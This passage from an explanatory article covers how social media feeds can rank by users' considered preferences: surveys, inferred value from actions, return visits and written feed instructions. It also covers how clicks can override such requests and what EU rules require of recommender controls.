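| Viewers who click and are satisfied | 0.12 × 0.30 = 3.6% | 0.06 × 0.80 = 4.8% |
| Viewers who click and are dissatisfied | 0.12 × 0.70 = 8.4% | 0.06 × 0.20 = 1.2% |

The local news replaces the celebrity item at the top when items are ranked by satisfied clicks instead of all clicks. The celebrity item would need to satisfy more than 40 per cent of its clickers to regain the lead. A score that counts only satisfied clicks treats a disappointing click as harmless. If each disappointing click cancelled half a satisfied one, the celebrity item would score −0.6 and the local news 4.2. The survey doesn't determine how much a disappointment should count, so somebody at the company has to decide. The score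 also leaves out people who were glad to read the headline and had no need to click.

The result can change again if dissatisfied people are less likely to answer the survey. Suppose 10,000 people see each item, and the app surveys everyone who clicks. Half of the satisfied clickers answer, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied ones do. For the celebrity item, the app receives 180 satisfied answers and 84 dissatisfied ones, so 68 per cent are satisfied. For the local news, it receives 240 and 12, so 95 per cent are satisfied. Multiplying these shares by the click rates gives 8.2 per cent for the celebrity item and 5.7 per cent for the local news, so the celebrity item ranks first again. In this example, the order is wrong whenever dissatisfied people are less than about 55 per cent as likely to answer as satisfied people.

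Engineers who knew these response rates could correct for them by weighting the answers, as they do for position. But the people who skip the survey don't reveal which group they belong to. *Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, weights answers so that respondents resemble all users in age, region, time on the platform and activity. This helps if, say, younger people answer less often, but not if annoyed people close the survey more often than others who match them in all these respects. To check for that, a company could pay a random group enough that nearly all of them answer.

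### What happened on large platforms

Facebook has used this method for Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and train a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. The ranking system then gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

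Meta compared the new model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. When the old rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. With the new model, they agreed 63.2 per cent of the time, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong. The new model also identified 66.1 per cent of the videos that did match, up from 45.4 per cent. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

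This is good evidence that a few answers can improve recommendations for many people, at least as measured by the survey question. But a video about a celebrity feud may match someone's interests perfectly even if they would rather not have spent the evening watching it. The survey used to judge the new ranking resembles the one used to train it, so higher ratings can't show whether the company asked the right question.

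Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. They asked some viewers whether a video matched their interests, others whether it was worth their time, and others how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. A model without any survey answers correctly predicted whether a person would return the next day 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answers about coming back raised this to 83 per cent. Answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

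They then trained a model to predict that answer and used it to adjust the ranking for 14 days. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content by 1.36 per cent. (The paper also gives these changes as percentage points.) Sessions per user rose by only 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect.

The question about coming back best predicted whether users came back, so it makes sense to use it if the aim is to keep users. But that is a poor reason to drop the question about whether a video was worth the time. Someone may return every night to videos they don't consider worth it, and their answer could be correct even though it fails to predict their return. A company that keeps only the questions that predict behaviour will end up using surveys to improve its forecasts of engagement.

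Gai (2026) describes EASQ, a system that adjusts a short-video platform's ranking as new questionnaire answers arrive, and reports that it improved satisfaction measures in A/B tests. At Pinterest, Kapil, Giemza and colleagues also train ranking models on survey answers.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 review by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, concluded that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding survey answers about individual items, or measures of quality, can improve retention further. It also found that changes to ranking seldom affect broad attitudes, such as well-being, enough for a typical experiment to detect. Cunningham's co-authors included staff from LinkedIn and Pinterest, according to *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview in Tech Policy Press. The podcast site Metacast says the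 review drew largely on an eight-hour session with people from seven major platforms. These people know about experiments that outsiders have never seen, though this also makes their reports hard for outsiders to check.

### Estimating value from several actions

If survey answers are scarce, a button that lets users clearly express a preference may serve a similar purpose. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each Twitter notification. They assumed nobody who valued a notification would press "See less often". This button was their anchor, the one action whose relation to value they took as known. They then used how often other actions occurred together with the anchor to estimate how strongly those actions indicated value.

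As a simplified example, suppose one in ten people who don't value a notification press the button. If 35 of 1,000 people who clicked the notification press the button, then about 350 of the 1,000 didn't value the notification. Someone who clicked therefore has about a 65 per cent chance of having valued it.

The calculation depends on getting the one-in-ten figure right. People often click on a notification to find out what it is before they reject it, so among people who don't value it, those who click may be more likely to press the button. If the rate for everyone who doesn't value it is one in twenty, an analyst who applies that rate to the people who clicked will infer from the same 35 presses that 700 of them didn't value it, and will put the chance of value at only 30 per cent. Something similar happened with three days of Twitter data from millions of users. When the model ignored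 the link between clicking and pressing the button, its estimated chance of value after a click was 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent it started from. When the model included the link, the estimate was 65 per cent.

The corrected model estimated the chance of value at 77 per cent after someone watched a video, 84 per cent after they followed a link and 93 per cent after they replied. It also captured patterns that a simple weighted sum would miss. If someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the chance was 91 per cent. If they opened it when they were already in the app, a long stay did not raise the chance.

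The high figure for replies is a reason for caution, since people who reply in anger may never press "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt accept that the choice of anchor partly defines "value". They rejected likes as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark posts or end conversations. They also had to guess the notifications' overall value, and assumed that those sent at random had none. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers, but did not do so in this study.

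### Return visits as evidence

Another approach looks at when people come back. In the two-selves model, someone either keeps opening the app or stops altogether. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, instead let each visit change how often the person returns. They assume that impulse and usefulness both bring people back, but that the effect of impulse fades faster. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely:

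visit rate now = μ + Σ [aβ₁e^(−β₁s) + bβ₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum covers all past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. The baseline rate is *μ*. On average, each visit leads directly to *a* extra visits through impulse and *b* through usefulness. *β₁* and *β₂* set how fast these effects fade, and *β₁* is larger than *β₂*.

Suppose one evening of feud videos has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and one evening of repair tutorials has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. With time in days, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, each evening adds the following to the daily visit rate:

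| Time since the visit | After feud videos | After repair tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both evenings lead directly to half an extra visit on average, so the number of visits can't distinguish them, but the timing can. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a system with enough data can work out how much of each person's visiting comes from impulse and how much from usefulness. It can then recommend whatever is useful.

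The method was tested only on simulated users whose behaviour followed the model. It failed to separate the two influences when both faded at the same rate, and became more accurate as the difference between the rates grew. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many, although a platform could pool data from similar users. The proof also assumes that the times of earlier visits don't affect what the person sees next, but most feeds adjust to each visit.

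The bigger problem is that the model doesn't cover long-term addiction, and Allcott and colleagues found that phone use is habit-forming. If an impulse can start a lasting habit, the model will count part of the habit as usefulness. Engagement-based ranking also does well by this kind of evidence, since it consistently keeps more users in the long run than a chronological feed does (Cunningham 2023, *Ranking by Engagement*). Users may come back because they benefit, but their return visits alone can't prove that.

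Returning to a particular item is more informative. Someone who saves a recipe and opens it again on Saturday has probably found a use for it. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes how Pinterest linked saved images to users' later visits and promoted items likely to bring people back. The number of active users rose by 0.1 per cent.

### Which signals deserve weight

Economists faced a similar problem with pensions, where people's choices often differ from what they say they want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five signs that a choice may not match what the person would want on reflection. Most of its evidence comes from saving and investment, but feeds have close equivalents.

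| Warning sign | Evidence from saving and investment | Possible equivalent in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four firms, 25–43% of staff joined a savings plan when they had to sign up, and 86–96% when enrolment was automatic | The next video plays by itself |
| Complexity | Enrolment was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on offer | A settings page has dozens of switches |
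| Little experience | After Enron collapsed, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers | Someone is in their first week on an app |
| Marketing | Investors pay very different fees for nearly identical index funds | A thumbnail promises more than the video delivers |
| Costs and benefits at different times | Workers plan to save more but don't | Someone saves a documentary for later |

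They illustrate the last of these with arithmetic that also fits the documentary. Suppose watching it takes an effort of 4 and brings a benefit of 6 the next day, and the person gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. A week ahead, the documentary is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so the person adds it to their list. On the night, the effort is immediate and the documentary is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they watch something else, and their two choices reveal opposite rankings.

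Beshears and colleagues recommend using six methods together, because each has weaknesses. One method is to model all of a person's behaviour, including mistakes, and then decide which parts of the model represent the person's interests. Agarwal and colleagues do roughly this, and their difficulty with habit shows what can go wrong if the model leaves something out.

A company can also remove the default. One employer required new staff to say yes or no to a savings plan within 30 days, and about 95 per cent answered. A feed could do the same by stopping after each video until the viewer chooses another.

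Experience can make choices more reliable evidence of what people want. New credit card customers pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that they are still learning and don't want to pay to be late. By the same logic, a reader's hundredth visit to a news site is better evidence than the first. The argument is weaker for an app that forms habits, since repeated use may make the choices worse.

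Averaging over many people removes random mistakes, but not mistakes they share, such as falling for the same misleading headline. Beshears and colleagues would also give more weight to people with expertise and no conflict of interest, but they warn that a short lesson rarely changes what people do.

The last method Beshears and colleagues discuss is asking people about their preferences. At one company, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Economists have traditionally dismissed such statements as empty talk. Beshears and colleagues argue that a good theory should explain both what people say and what they do. They also suggest asking people how confident they are in a choice, and trusting the choice more when confidence is high.

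By these standards, a typed search deserves more weight than a video that started automatically. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) regards people's settings as the most reliable evidence of long-term value on many platforms, but notes that only a fraction of users change them. Where settings are missing, it suggests looking at whom people follow. Following someone is a deliberate choice, but a follow that has lasted for years may only mean that the person never got round to unfollowing.

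### Who decides which self counts

In all of these methods, the designer chooses the survey question, the anchor or the assumption about which effects fade. Critics can fairly object that the designer is therefore choosing which version of the user to serve. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they thought more carefully, but concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences, whatever the term might mean.

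One argument for variety in recommendations is that people explore too little, so a good recommender may have to show them things their behaviour suggests they don't want. But people who plan ahead can also ask for too much variety, as Simonson's snack experiment suggested, so a designer who adds variety to serve users' considered preferences may repeat their mistake.

People may also have no settled preferences. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on the idea of true preference in economics, notes that people's choices vary with features of the situation that have nothing to do with their welfare. People also change over time. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who may come to love salad and despise meat. If a feed caused such a change, the person might have objected to the feed beforehand but approve of it afterwards.

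One reply is that engagement-based ranking also favours one version of the user, the version who clicks, so a company that refuses to ask what people want on reflection has still made a choice. This is a good argument against treating clicks as neutral, but it doesn't show that the designer's alternative is better.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also argue that an imperfect inference can be useful. The correction for position improved search results even though no one fully knew what searchers were thinking. Similarly, a smart pantry can keep ordering fruit as usual but be slower to buy bigger bags of Doritos, without determining whether its owner truly loves them. This allows for the several reasons the owner may have for eating them.

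Beshears and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by comparing the adviser to a doctor, whose advice the patient can ignore. They think governments should advise people only when the different measures of their interests agree, and should always let them opt out. When the measures conflict, the government should withdraw. A feed's designers could follow the first part of this rule by promoting local news only if survey answers, return visits and people's settings all supported it. But they can't withdraw in the same way, because something has to appear at the top of the screen. An opt-out also gives people less control than it may seem to. Automatic enrolment in the four savings plans raised membership by 50 to 67 percentage points, although everyone was free to leave. If people treat feeds in the same way, whoever sets the default ranking will decide what most of them see.

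## Feeds that follow users' written instructions

Until recently, someone who disliked what a feed showed them mostly had to retrain it by changing what they clicked. Some platforms now accept instructions. On Instagram, a control called Your Algorithm shows people which topics the system has inferred they like and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram's owner, Meta, extended the control to the app's main feed in June 2026 and launched a version on Facebook in October. Facebook users can also type a request in their own words, such as "fewer disaster videos".

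A request like this is a stated preference about a whole feed. The platform has to interpret the request, turn it into a ranking, and decide what to do if the person then clicks on a disaster video.

### From a sentence to a ranking

Ranking systems have long grouped similar posts, but they represent the groups as lists of numbers that people can't read. In a post reprinted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explains that language models can now name these groups, for example "men's fashion". The app can then show people a list of their supposed interests and let them correct it.

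A typed request goes through the same steps in reverse. A language model reads the sentence and picks out the topics it refers to, and the system raises or lowers the scores of posts on those topics. Meta says that it combines instructions with the signals it already uses, according to Trattner. In simplified form,

score = score from behaviour + adjustment from requests

For example, a disaster video might score 1.2 based on the user's behaviour, and a gardening video 0.8. If a request for fewer disaster videos subtracts 0.6, the disaster video drops to 0.6 and the gardening video ranks first. But a disaster video that started at 1.5 would still score 0.9 and stay ahead, so the request makes such videos rarer without excluding them.

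Meta says recommendations adapt "within the same session", according to *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask people who tap "Interested" or "Not interested" to explain what they liked or disliked.

Researchers have tried using the language model in other ways. In *PILOT* (2025), an experimental tool for editing feeds, the model doesn't score posts but proposes rules, which take effect only after the user accepts them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge Bluesky posts against each user's description of a feed. The model first filtered out irrelevant or unwanted posts and then rated the rest. When the researchers combined these steps, posts on subjects the user had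 ruled out got high ratings for their other merits, much as the disaster video with a score of 1.5 stays ahead despite the request.

TikTok's Manage Topics settings change how often the feed recommends videos on more than ten broad topics, such as travel or sport. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) states that these settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". For content they don't want to see at all, people can use separate keyword filters, which block videos containing a chosen word. A newer version also uses AI to catch synonyms.

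MySky, a feed for Bluesky, lets users adjust the ranking with sliders. An article by its makers, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), shows a feed that draws 30 per cent of its candidate posts from accounts the user follows, 20 per cent from posts those accounts liked, 25 per cent from familiar authors or topics, and 25 per cent from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. MySky then scores each post on how likely the user is to engage with it and on how constructive it is, and the user sets the weight of each score.

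Changing these weights can reverse the order of two posts, just as changing the weights for likes and replies can. On MySky the user sets the weights, rather than the company's staff as on X. Sliders also force users to make trade-offs, which they could avoid in a typed request by asking for more of everything. But users can adjust only what the designers included, and the designers still decide what counts as constructive.

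### What "fewer disaster videos" leaves open

Someone who types "fewer disaster videos" may be tired of strangers' flood footage but still want flood reports from the local newspaper. They may or may not want to stop seeing documentaries about the *Titanic*. Perhaps they dislike the alarming music and would welcome a calm video on keeping water out of a cellar. They may want a break this week, while the news is bad, or a permanent change. If source, subject, tone and duration each have only two possible readings, the request could describe sixteen different feeds, and the user hasn't specified how many disaster videos to remove.

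Trattner therefore argues that an app should explain how it has interpreted a request and let the person correct it. Popowski and colleagues had a language model interview people about what they wanted. The researchers think people struggle to describe a feed because they don't foresee the choices involved, and call this problem the "articulation gap".

In one experiment, 400 Americans each described a feed they would like. About half then answered a model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The others were told to think about similar points and write a second description. One person first asked for unbiased, reliable news. After the interview, the description called for news relevant to the United States, the highest ratings for calm posts that linked to a reputable source, and penalties for posts in capital letters.

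Participants then compared the feeds built from their first and second descriptions and rated the top twenty posts in each. Of those who had been interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent the old one and 23 per cent had no preference. Among those who had only received instructions, preferences split almost evenly. The interview therefore seems to have helped where a second attempt with a list of things to consider did not.

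But the participants saw each feed only once, and they earned $11 for about 40 minutes of work. Few people would sit through an interview for every feed they wanted to change. The model also offered examples with its questions, so some preferences in the final description, such as those about capital letters, may have started as its suggestions to people who had no settled view.

A feed may be unable to follow a request even when the request is clear. The headline of Bell (2026), *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, makes an exception for people who want more posts from accounts they follow. Mosseri says Instagram is working on requests for people and moods. On Threads, another Meta app, a request can fail because the app does not recommend that kind of content or does not have enough of it.

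### When the user clicks anyway

Suppose a user's request lowers the score of disaster videos by 0.6, but the user still clicks one every five days. The platform could respond in at least three ways. It could raise the score by 0.1 for each click, so that six clicks cancel the request. It could ignore the clicks but halve the request's effect every ten days. Or it could keep the request in full effect for 30 days, whatever the user clicks.

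| Days since the request | Clicks so far | Clicks count | Request fades | Fixed pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| 20 | 4 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 (pause ends) |
| 40 | 8 | +0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

The request can stop affecting the order of the videos before its effect on the scores reaches zero. If the behaviour scores stay the same, the disaster video that dropped to 0.6 will rank above the gardening video again after three clicks if clicks weaken the request, or after about six days if the request fades with time.

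Counting clicks suits people who change their minds, since they don't have to go back to the settings. It works badly for people who made the request because they expected to click, such as the man who has stopped gambling. His request would wear off after six lapses, while someone with no interest in gambling, who never needed the request, would keep it forever. His request may also wear off faster as he clicks, because each click brings more betting videos and so more chances to click.

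Six clicks may not be evidence of a change of mind. Suppose people who still want fewer disaster videos open 30 per cent of the ones they see, and people who have changed their minds open 40 per cent. Someone who asked for fewer sees twenty and opens six. By Bayes' rule, each video they open multiplies the odds of a change of mind by 0.4/0.3, and each one they skip multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.7. Together the twenty videos multiply the odds by about 0.65, so a change of mind is less likely than before. The system still cancels the request because it counts the six clicks and ignores the fourteen skips. A rule like this will eventually cancel the request of anyone who opens a disaster video now and then.

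Requests that fade suit temporary wants, such as avoiding news of a match until the weekend, and they prevent old instructions from shaping a feed long after people have forgotten them. But a person with a lasting aim has to keep repeating the request. Fading works better for topics that people add than for topics they remove. If someone asks for Portuguese lessons, a temporary boost gives them a chance to watch some, and their viewing can then keep the lessons in the feed. If someone asks for no betting videos and the request works, they will rarely click on betting, so when the request fades the system may rely on their old clicks and recommend betting videos again.

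A fixed pause protects people from their own clicks, but it frustrates anyone who changes their mind on the second day and can't end it early. An immediate off switch would help them, but it would also let people end the pause on impulse. The designers could require a short wait before the switch takes effect, like the delays that Allcott and colleagues tested for screen-time limits. They must also decide what happens to clicks made during the pause. If the system saves them up, the six clicks in the table will raise the score by 0.6 on day 30, and the person will see more disaster videos than before the pause.

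Platforms already use parts of these rules. When Threads introduced written requests in February 2026, users had to publish a post beginning "Dear Algo", which changed their feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other users could repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. A user's public request for more poetry may be partly for their followers' benefit, but since June users have also been able to make requests privately. They can choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*.

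Behaviour can still have a longer effect despite these limits. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. Facebook's older "Show more" button also raised a post's score only temporarily, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*.

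Meta also offers a longer pause, which lets Facebook users "snooze" all suggested posts for 30 days, according to its *User Control*. Someone who only wanted to avoid posts about disasters would also stop seeing suggested posts about gardening.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping a log of each person's instructions, which they could edit later. Buttons beside each instruction would let them strengthen it if the feed had changed too little, or weaken it if the feed had changed too much. A log would at least let people find forgotten requests, though it would not determine how much clicks should count. If it also showed how much each request still affected the feed, people would notice when their clicks were weakening one.

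### Whether the controls work

The best outside evidence on how a platform responds to such conflicts comes from a test of an older control, TikTok's "Not Interested" button. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button using accounts run by software. They gave each account an apparent interest in a topic by having it watch videos on that topic, then copied its viewing history into several new accounts. Because the copies had the same history, any large difference between their later feeds had to come from what they did next.

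After this training, 44.5 per cent of the videos on one account's feed were about cooking, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that had skipped everything. The researchers then changed how the copies behaved and counted the cooking videos among the next 200 each received.

| What the copied accounts did with cooking videos | Share of the feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
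| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not clearly different from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. The researchers also ran fifteen longer trials, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten trials, with no clear difference in the other five. The accounts watched each video before marking it, so TikTok received signs of both interest and disinterest in the same video, and its system mostly followed the sign of disinterest.

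The effect was less consistent once accounts stopped rejecting a topic. After 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if the first account then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, relapses occurred in all five cooking trials, four of the fitness trials and two of the betting trials. Among accounts that had used "Not Interested", relapses occurred in two of five trials each for cooking and fitness, and less often for betting.

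A relapse would be the right response for a person who had come to like cooking videos again, but the wrong one for someone who had slipped back into watching them. We can't learn from the test which response TikTok's users would want, because the accounts had no preferences. The software running them also rejected every video it recognised as being on the topic, which a person might not bother to do, since the button is in the share menu or appears after a long press.

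Kaplan and colleagues did not test Manage Topics or written requests, and Popowski and colleagues tested a system they had built themselves. Neither study shows whether a typed request on Facebook changes the feed as quickly as Meta says, or how long the change lasts when the user's clicks contradict the request. Researchers could test both by adapting the method of copied accounts. They would type the request in only one of two matching accounts, then click on the same number of disaster videos in each.

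### How many people use them

Even a control that works perfectly has little overall effect if few people use it. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research that found people rarely adopt controls for limiting unwanted content, because the controls are hard to use or don't work well. Kim and colleagues note that people often struggle to use feed controls effectively and may not understand how their actions change what they see.

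Companies publish usage figures that don't show how many people change their settings. TikTok says people have used its keyword filters on more than 200 million words. If each person filtered ten words, that would be 20 million people, or about 2 per cent of an audience of one billion, but the true average could be much higher or lower. MySky's makers report more than 60,000 daily users. These people have chosen a feed with visible settings, but the figure doesn't show how many have moved a slider.

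Social Media Today's article on the June launch predicts that people won't use Instagram's control because they prefer convenience. It also suggests that Meta is counting on this, since automatic recommendations keep people on its apps for longer. Mosseri says that giving people more control is in the company's interest. Neither the article nor Mosseri gives usage figures. Typing a sentence is easier than searching through menus, so written requests may attract people who ignored the older controls, but they would still have to think of making a request.

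Low use also limits how well a system can learn from requests. Meta (2022) explains that when it built "Show more" and "Show less", it had far fewer examples to train on than the billions that likes and other interactions provide. A model may therefore be better at predicting clicks than at interpreting "show less", even if the request better reflects what the user wants.

### Trattner's proposals and European law

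Trattner wants to distinguish training a profile through behaviour from correcting it deliberately, and makes three proposals:

- If a person pauses or removes something, the instruction should stay in force for its stated duration unless they deliberately change it.
- People should be able to suspend one interest that the system has inferred and keep the rest of their preferences.
- The platform should explain how it will choose recommendations afterwards.

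Under the first proposal, clicks could not gradually weaken a pause. Trattner would still allow a softer request to "show less" to adapt to behaviour, as long as its meaning is clear. That seems a reasonable compromise, because people can choose between a flexible request and a firm one. But they have to know which they need, and someone who underestimates how often they will click may pick the flexible one.

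The second proposal addresses a weakness of resetting a feed. After a reset on Instagram, the system starts learning again from what the person does, so it may go back to recommending what they were trying to escape. They also lose recommendations they liked. The third proposal is needed because other posts have to replace the ones a person removes. Someone who removes disaster videos might get posts from accounts they follow, or whatever is popular that day, which could include more disaster videos.

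Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change or influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content, which the article does not require, must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ordering applies.

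Article 38 adds a duty for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests. This lets people turn personalisation off, but it doesn't help someone who wants personalised gardening videos without the disasters. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general duty to offer a full reset.

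The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to the three proposals. They recommend that young users be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when assessing whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could extend protection to adults. In mid-November 2026 the Commission was still preparing it, and that work covered unfair personalisation. Trattner wants the Act to specify protections beyond the existing rules. For now, an adult whose request stops affecting the feed after six clicks may learn from the terms and conditions that clicks influence the feed. Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act do not oblige the platform to keep following the request.
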